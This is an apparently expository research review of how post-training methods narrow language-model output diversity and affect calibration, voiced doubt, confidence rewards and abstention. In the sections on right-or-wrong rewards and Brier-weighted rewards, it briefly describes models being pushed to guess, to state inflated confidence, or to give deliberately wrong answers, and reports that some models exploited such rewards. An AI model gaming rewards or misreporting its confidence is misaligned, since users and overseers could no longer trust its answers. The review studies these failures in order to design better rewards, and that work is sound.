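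The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and *K* = 3 on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's details and symptoms and must name conditions from a list of plausible diagnoses. The second task uses HotPotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs, but with one or both of those paragraphs removed. The third, MBPP, is a set of short programming problems. For comparison, they sampled three separate answers from a model trained to give one, and also prompted that model to list three.

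| Task | Method | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer (%) | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Trained for one, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50 | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | Trained for one, prompted for three | 0.67 | 42 | 695 |
| Diagnosis | Trained for three | 0.79 | 42 | 677 |
| Incomplete questions | Trained for one, sampled three times | 0.17 | 19 | 1,466 |
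| Incomplete questions | Trained for one, prompted for three | 0.23 | 17 | 551 |
| Incomplete questions | Trained for three | 0.27 | 19 | 544 |
| Programming | Trained for one, sampled three times | 0.98 | 29 | 512 |
| Programming | Trained for one, prompted for three | 0.95 | 35 | 695 |
| Programming | Trained for three | 1.35 | 49 | 235 |

In diagnosis, a model trained to give three answers found more of the plausible conditions than a model trained to give one, but its first answer was less accurate. Across 30 answers per patient, it gave about eight different diagnoses, compared with about four for the single-answer model. Listing answers together also took fewer tokens than generating them in separate attempts, which repeat much of the same reasoning.

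The results on the other two tasks need more caution. On the incomplete questions, 17% of the answer sets from the model trained for one answer contained a correct answer, but an answer drawn from those sets was correct 19% of the time. These figures can't both be true of the same samples, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In programming, Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their syntax trees differed. This overstates the number of strategies, since two of the three programs in their example convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in whether they store the text first.

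### Agreement as a sign of certainty

A narrow model also gives less information about its own uncertainty. Many methods ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. Majority voting measures confidence by the winning answer's share of the votes. *Semantic entropy* groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) converts this entropy, SE, into a confidence of $e^{-SE}$.

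In the hedging example, a model that answers X 60% of the time has a semantic entropy of 0.67 nats and a confidence of 0.51. After training teaches it to always answer X, its entropy is zero and its confidence is 1, but it is still right only 60% of the time. Yang's locked problems, where attempts concentrate on one wrong answer, can mislead these methods in the same way.

Voting works best when a model's mistakes disagree with each other. Suppose each attempt is right with probability 0.4. If the other 0.6 is on a single wrong answer, a large vote will pick that answer. If 60 wrong answers have 0.01 each, the vote will pick the right one. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates the kinds of variety involved. Since the answer determines whether the checker accepts it, the entropy of a policy's outputs *Y* splits into three parts:

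$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_+H(Y \mid R=1) + p_-H(Y \mid R=0)$$

*R* is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of accepted and rejected answers. The last part, variety among wrong answers, is zero in the first case and 2.46 nats in the second. Training could remove this variety and reverse the result of the vote without changing the accuracy of a single attempt. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* therefore proposes a reward that gathers correct answers into one group and keeps wrong ones spread out.

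Tests of real models support the contrast between pretraining and reward. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Agreement among a base model's answers was a well-calibrated measure of confidence, even in small models, while many models with further training were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. This is expected, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. Writing out reasoning before the answer could also spoil calibration.

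The effect of RLVR is less clear. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 16 answers improved the base model's result by 24% and the result of Think, the fully trained reasoning model, by 0.4%. But Think already solved 93% of the problems with one answer, so it had little room to improve.

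Versions trained by RLVR directly from the base model, called RL-Zero, gained 22% to 26% from voting, so RLVR alone did little to reduce the benefit of voting in this family. Accuracy also changed little, from 56% for the base model to between 50% and 61% for these versions, so stronger training might have had a larger effect. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to answers converging on the misconception, but voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, so narrowing during later training can't be the whole cause.

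*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) gives evidence in favour of reinforcement learning. It compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, measuring a model's confidence before and after it writes its reasoning. After reinforcement learning, confidence before the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the model would succeed, but confidence after it was more useful than with the other two methods. Discarding low-confidence attempts improved the answer combined from the remaining ones, whereas after distillation the same filter made the combined answer worse. Jin and colleagues had found that GRPO weakened the link between token probabilities and correctness, but they compared a model only with its earlier state, not with models trained by other methods.

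### How preference tuning narrows a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the human preferences behind methods such as DPO themselves cause narrowing, because people tend to like familiar text. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the base model finds likely:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is then

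$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good and α is zero, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, as it does with a perfect checker. If α equals β, the ratio is squared, so an answer that was twice as likely as the other becomes four times as likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bonus with 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if it was more probable under a base model, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Part of this tendency may reflect real quality, since a clear answer can be both more probable and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer,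 so we can't tell from them how much a given model will narrow. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more preference data doesn't remove the bias.

Preference tuning isn't always the largest cause of diversity loss. Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity after every training stage of Olmo 3. They converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

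| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

The Think model learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, which removed most of the variety in its outputs before direct preference optimization (DPO) began. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a wider range of sources, which restored some variety that DPO later removed. The effect of DPO therefore depended on how much variety was left when it began.

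*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity in an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, fell at every training stage, including the final RLVR stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently reduce diversity. Some models start out more varied than the target data and others less, and further fine-tuning can correct either problem.

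### Similar answers from different models

Asking several models could make up for the narrowness of each, but only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 65% of the time, and at least one model is right 94% of the time. If all three always give the same answer, both figures are 60%.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give similar responses even to open-ended requests. They took 100 requests from real conversations and collected 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models. They measured similarity by comparing the responses' embeddings, with 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. Within one model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar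 responses to a request came from about eight models on average. If the models were completely distinct, all 50 would have come from a single model.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request have to be. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests, but only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared responses that express different ideas to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study had reported 61.2% of pairs above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains unexplained.

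They also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% used the river, 13.6% used the weaver, and the rest used many rarer images. In 2,150 of the original study's responses, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% a weaving image. The responses therefore clustered around one image, not two, and were even less varied than the original description implied.

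Neither study shows that models are narrower than people. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that language models had written most of them. The similarity also doesn't show that the models learned from each other's outputs. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with generated text as possible causes, but they didn't test either one.

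### More than one model in the training loop

Training on each other's outputs may slow models' decline if the models differ. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model (OPT-125M or GPT-2). After training on its share, each copy wrote continuations of real passages. They then pooled and shuffled all the continuations, divided them equally among the copies and repeated the process for ten rounds. They measured the models' average perplexity on real text.

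A single model did best at first because it trained on all the data. Its perplexity then rose quickly, while a group of 16 models started badly but improved. A group of four had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds in both model families. The best number of models was smaller over shorter runs and rose to 16 with the larger OPT-350M. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most and reduced the differences between groups, but changed the best number of models only slightly.

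Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text like its own, while text from another model may contain something it lacks. A simpler explanation is that in a group of 16, each model trains on a sixteenth of the data per round, so poor generated text changes it less. They accept this as part of the answer but report that the amount of data can't account for the whole difference. The main experiments used beam search, which strongly favours the most probable text, although random sampling at temperature 1 produced a similar pattern.

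The experiment measures diversity by the number of models, so 16 copies count as 16 distinct models even though they differ only in which random share of the text they received. The number of commercial models would be a poor measure of diversity if their answers are as alike as the hivemind study suggests. Perplexity also doesn't measure the number of ideas, so the claim that knowledge collapses into a few ideas is an extrapolation from these results.

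### The case for narrow outputs

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 38% on MBPP, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. A user who asks one mathematics question benefits from a model that gives the right answer every time. The Think model solved 93% of the school problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, although both could solve nearly all of them within 16 attempts.

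Narrower models can also write better. On story prompts, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This result suits someone who wants one story better than it suits someone who wants ten different ideas, or a large public that reads variations of the same story.

Users may be able to recover some variety through prompting. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several responses, with a probability for each, instead of one. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked GPT-4o simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, a plain request for all valid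 answers covered 92.8% of them, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. All five made the responses more varied by embedding measures. With the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% of the responses they could classify to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. More varied wording may therefore explain part of the improvement.

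Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was suppressing the model's written reasoning. The prompting results show that a narrowed model can still produce many of the missing answers, but not that it can produce all of them. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some of a trained model's layers to their pretrained state, and this gave more diversity than verbalized sampling alone in all three model families it tested. Prompting also doesn't help users who don't know there are other answers to ask for.

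## Do models trained on their own outputs still say when they are unsure?

A reasoning model can express uncertainty in two places. While working on a problem, it may write "wait" or "perhaps" and recheck a step. With its answer, it may state the probability that the answer is right. Training can change one of these without changing the other. For example, a model may repeatedly question its reasoning and still state 99% confidence in its answer.

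### Doubt in the reasoning

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term *epistemic verbalization* for words that express doubt about the reasoning so far. Kim, Luo and colleagues had GPT-5 search answers from ten models for cases where a model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right result. Models without special training in long reasoning did this in fewer than 1% of their answers, usually after a visible contradiction or a failed check. Reasoning models did it hundreds of times each, and 22% to 35% of their corrections began with doubt about a step that had no visible error.

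On average, only 24% of these doubts arose when the reasoning had gone wrong. Kim and colleagues still consider them useful, because without them an error that leads to no contradiction would go unnoticed.

To test this, they took failed attempts by two base models, cut them off at various points, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. Some would have recovered anyway, since a second try from an early point can succeed by chance. But when the cut came 90% of the way through, almost none recovered without the phrase, while some still did with it. The test covers only failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how often the phrase would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

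A written "wait" makes a check much more likely to follow, which is enough to explain the experiment. Their theory is that doubt can't affect the rest of an answer until the model writes it down, because each new token depends only on the text so far. This is too strong because a language model can reuse the internal computations it made at earlier tokens, so unwritten doubt may still have some influence.

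### What a worked solution does to doubt

In self-distillation, the teacher has a solution in its prompt, so it has little reason to express doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much doubt this removes. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason on a larger model's answers, and 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then counted occurrences of ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

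| Added to the prompt | Correct (%) | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing a full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution with its reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Part of the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from length, since shorter answers have fewer words of every kind. With the full solution, answers were about one-seventh as long, and words expressing doubt were about a third as frequent, falling from 14 to 4.7 per thousand tokens. The solution without its reasoning greatly raised accuracy but left most of the doubt in place.

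Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of the model on 800 of its own correct answers. One copy was trained on answers the model wrote without help, which were about 12,000 tokens long. The other was trained on answers it wrote while it could see the full solution, which were about 2,000 tokens long. The table gives accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
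|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Trained on unaided answers | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Trained on solution-guided answers | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, so mistakes in the data can't explain the collapse. Kim and colleagues argue that the model learned to write as if it had a solution in front of it, which it didn't have during the tests. But the two sets also differ in length, so the model may have failed because it learned to skip steps it needed, and not only because it stopped voicing doubt.

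In their companion study, Kim and colleagues found that as few as 800 training examples could teach a model to express doubt or train it not to. They conclude that strong reasoning depends less on a special internal mechanism than on a habit of language. If so, a short round of training on confident answers can remove that habit from a model that already has it.

### GRPO compared with self-distillation

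Fine-tuning on finished answers is a crude form of self-distillation. Kim and colleagues also compared SDPO, a published on-policy version, with GRPO. They used a set of about 14,000 mathematics problems for both methods and kept the SDPO teacher fixed throughout training.

On the DeepSeek model, GRPO slightly increased the number of doubt words and raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023. SDPO with full solutions reduced the number of doubt words and lowered accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. When the teacher was given solutions without their reasoning, accuracy still fell, but by less.

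Qwen3-8B can run with or without a long reasoning phase. When it used this phase, it initially produced more doubt words than the DeepSeek model, and both methods reduced them. GRPO kept accuracy on the two competitions largely stable, so some of the doubt was apparently unnecessary. SDPO removed more doubt words, and accuracy fell below that of the original model. Without the reasoning phase, Qwen3-8B started with short answers and low accuracy. GRPO made the answers longer, added doubt words and quickly improved the training score. SDPO made the answers even shorter than they were at the start, improved the training score slowly, and lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25% to 23%.

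Doubt and accuracy fall together in these comparisons, but SDPO also changes much else about a model. Kim and colleagues therefore suppressed the doubt words directly during GRPO. Wherever the DeepSeek model wrote one of the ten words, they set that token's advantage to −0.5 or lower, even if the answer was right, so every update made those words less likely. Answers became shorter and accuracy dropped, though less than under SDPO.

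This is the best evidence that losing doubt does harm, because the researchers changed the doubt words deliberately. But the test is imperfect, because the comparison was with ordinary GRPO and penalizing ten common words could also disrupt reasoning in other ways. "Check" and "actually" have uses that involve no doubt, and shorter answers leave less room for calculation. The drop may have been smaller because the model expressed doubt in words outside the list, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or because SDPO also does harm in other ways.

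When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update, answers became even shorter and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop, in which a more confident student makes the teacher more confident. Zucchet and Linderman had found little difference between a fixed and a slowly moving teacher, but they trained on chemistry and tracked entropy, which may not reveal when a model expresses less uncertainty.

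### Why chemistry improved and mathematics did not

In chemistry, SDPO had raised accuracy quickly while making answers much shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to how many kinds of problem the training covers. Expressing uncertainty is of little use when a model has learned a fixed procedure for a familiar type of question. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and its test questions come from the same six. A coding set on which SDPO also did well uses the same 131 problems for training and testing. In mathematics, the training set was much more varied, and the tests used competition problems that were not in it.

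Chemistry and mathematics differ in other ways too, so the researchers also varied the number of problems within mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B, without its reasoning phase, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO reached high training scores quickly, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's.

On new problems, by contrast, SDPO did the most damage when the model had trained on the fewest problems. Training on more problems reduced the harm, but even with the full training set, the model ended up below its original accuracy. When training covered few problems, the rising training score hid the harm. In chemistry, self-distillation brought gains, but the self-distilled models improved little with extra attempts, a weakness that average accuracy doesn't measure.

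### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Words that express doubt help a model find the answer, but a user mostly needs to know how far to trust the answer. Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward a model for reporting that. If a model can't solve a question but has a one-in-five chance of guessing the answer, a guess earns an average reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

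If the model guesses in five of ten attempts, with one guess right, and admits ignorance in the other five, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. GRPO gives the right guess an advantage of +3 and each of the other nine attempts −0.33. The guesses average +0.33 and the admissions −0.33, so training makes guessing more common and admitting ignorance rarer.

The reward doesn't depend on the confidence percentage a model states, so training doesn't correct a percentage that is too high. If high percentages accompany right answers slightly more often than low ones do, each update makes high percentages a little more likely, and the model can start stating them on questions it gets wrong.

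Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The trained model answered 42.5% of the questions correctly, so it must have been nearly as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Even if its confidence in every right answer was 1, its confidence in the wrong ones would need to average about 0.97.

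This probably describes the probabilities the model gave to its outputs, not percentages it wrote down. Ma and colleagues also report that a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which matches their results for token probabilities. For stated percentages, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The same training run can therefore appear to increase or decrease a model's overconfidence, depending on how confidence is defined.

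### Evidence that stated confidence improves

Four studies measured stated confidence before and after ordinary RLVR. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Ma and colleagues, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) all used Qwen3-8B.

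The table reports expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of answers. It also reports AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The last column estimates a model's average confidence as its accuracy plus its ECE, which is correct if the model is overconfident in every bin.

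| Study and test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Damani and colleagues, other tasks | 53.3 → 53.9 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59.3 → 64.2 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
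| Wang and colleagues, other tasks | 45.4 → 43.9 | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 43.9 → 70.6 | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Fan and colleagues, coding | 45.5 → 58.1 | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.76 |

On the kind of task used for training, ECE fell in every study, which contradicts the simple claim that RLVR ruins calibration. But most of the improvement came from accuracy rising towards a confidence that was already too high. In the study by Damani and colleagues, the trained model's scores match those of a model that always states 100% confidence. On other tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so it did not catch up with confidence, and ECE rose.

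Fan and colleagues report the strongest evidence on the other side. In mathematics, their trained model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In coding, the model's average confidence also seems to have fallen. Training on code reduced ECE in mathematics too, from 0.47 to 0.34. However, Ma and colleagues saw AUROC fall with the same starting model and algorithm, and with mathematics problems from the same collection. The two studies used different prompts and tests, and AUROC varied considerably across Fan and colleagues' three training runs. RLVR therefore has no single effect on how informative stated confidence is.

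Reasoning for longer before answering may help models say when they are unsure. Damani and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models improved their calibration by reflecting on their answers, although one also found that deeper reasoning could increase overconfidence.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated number matters. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), has the model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

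$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

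For any answer, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the hedging example, where X is right 60% of the time and Y the other 40%, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Answer and stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier score alone | RLCR |
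|---|---|---|---|
| X, 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| X, 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Y, 40% | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| An answer known to be wrong, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being correct. A reward based only on correctness is the same whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence. A reward based only on the Brier score is highest when the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence. RLCR combines the two, so the model earns the highest expected reward by giving its best answer and stating 60% confidence.

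Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a reward combining correctness with a Brier penalty can favor deliberate errors over honest answers if the penalty's weight is above 1. With a weight of 2, a model that reports 30% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or −0.12. It would get zero for giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The researchers also report that models learned to exploit such rewards on practical datasets. Adding a correctness reward to the logarithmic score has the same problem at any weight, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

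In experiments by Damani and colleagues, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03, from 0.37 with ordinary RLVR, while accuracy was 62.1% rather than 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 rather than 0.46, which still leaves an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, the model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

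Two further tests separated the effect of the reward from that of writing about uncertainty. Prompting the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip that analysis raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

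Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy from RLCR than Damani and colleagues had. On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0% when models trained with either method had to state their confidence, but the gap over all five mathematics benchmarks was only 0.9 points. In later mathematics tests, Wang and colleagues found RLCR about one point more accurate than ordinary RLVR, while Fan and colleagues found it two to three points less accurate than GRPO.

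Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a conflict between accuracy and calibration during training. If right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, making right answers more common also raises average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its average confidence, so an update that helps one goal hurts the other. This is compatible with the proof that RLCR's optimum has no such trade-off, because the conflict arises in the updates made before training reaches that optimum.

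The proposed alternative, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward affects only the tokens in that part of the output. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.13, compared with 56.5% and 0.14 for RLCR.

DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. If the target were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by stating 60% but only 0.40 by stating 100%. DCPO reduces this incentive to exaggerate by mixing the group's average accuracy into the target. With equal weights and a large group, the targets become 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would still do best by stating 80%, even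 though only 60% of its answers are right.

### Confidence that clusters on a few values

Calibration rewards can only give a model feedback on the confidence values it states. Wang and colleagues found that three openly available models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and mostly gave the same few high values to wrong answers as to right ones. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its expected calibration error fell, but it kept using few distinct values, and its confidence on the training problems became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

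They trace this to the same rule that favours A over B in the running example: the update to an option is proportional to its current probability. Suppose a model should state 60% confidence but states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 60% in the other. The pressure towards 60% is then about 25 times weaker than if it stated each value half the time. With groups of eight attempts, 92% of groups contain no attempt that states 60%.

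As a result, confidence falls too little on harder problems. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath benchmark than on MATH500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT, a proposed remedy, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and assigns each answer a confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own correctness. If a model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a confidence of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The training set is then balanced to include every confidence value equally often. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it learns the reasoning only from right ones.

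Starting from CalibSFT improved all five calibration methods tested. For RLCR, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 in mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks, and accuracy rose by almost two points on each. CalibSFT alone was less successful, because on other tasks the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than before the fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. In their method, CREDO, the model writes its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, and software then compares the probabilities of two reserved tokens, H and L, at the next position:

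$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}$$

This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, even if the model never writes a better number by chance. CREDO also gives more weight during training to attempts whose outcome differs most from the confidence.

Fan and colleagues took the model trained with GRPO, one of the older methods, and replaced the confidence number it wrote with the average of all the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Without any further training, AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.86 in mathematics and from 0.75 to 0.83 in coding. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about its mistakes that was missing from its stated confidence. ECE barely changed, so the weighted average was still too high.

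### Abstention

Better confidence estimates are useful mainly if someone acts on them, for instance by withholding doubtful answers. A reward can also teach the model itself to abstain. Tan and colleagues build on a scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain.

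Users differ in how much risk they accept, so a developer may not know which *t* to use. Tan and colleagues show that averaging this scheme's rewards over many thresholds produces a reward for honest confidence. If the weight on each threshold is 2(1 − *t*) and the model answers whenever its stated confidence *q* exceeds the threshold, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong answer earns −*q*², which are the RLCR rewards. Training a model with RLCR therefore gives it the same incentives as training it to answer or abstain without telling it in advance how large the penalty for a mistake will be.

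Direct tests of whether models decline to answer are less encouraging. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, as evidence that models have trouble declining when they should and that training them to reason often makes this worse.

Fan and colleagues tested a different kind of abstention, in which software keeps only the answers with the highest confidence. The table shows the percentage of kept answers that were correct.

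| Method | Mathematics, top 50% kept | Mathematics, top 90% kept | Coding, top 50% kept | Coding, top 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 66.6 | 57.2 | 43.7 |
| GRPO | 92.7 | 88.8 | 79.7 | 59.9 |
| RLCR | 95.2 | 87.8 | 80.9 | 56.2 |
| DCPO | 95.8 | 90.9 | 86.3 | 61.1 |
| CREDO | 98.6 | 92.7 | 88.5 | 61.7 |

Ordinary GRPO improved these results greatly, partly because the trained model was right more often. The calibration methods mattered most when the software kept only half the answers. In coding, CREDO's lead over DCPO when half the answers are kept is within the variation between runs.

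CREDO's clearer advantage is that developers can set the confidence threshold more finely. In mathematics it offered 372 different thresholds, compared with 15 to 22 for the other trained models. In coding, half of DCPO's answers shared its highest confidence value, so no threshold could separate them.

### Does low entropy cause overconfidence?

Low entropy can cause overconfidence when confidence is based on the model's probabilities or on agreement among its answers. The hedging example illustrates this, and Jin and colleagues' experiments with entropy bonuses provide evidence that it happens in real models.

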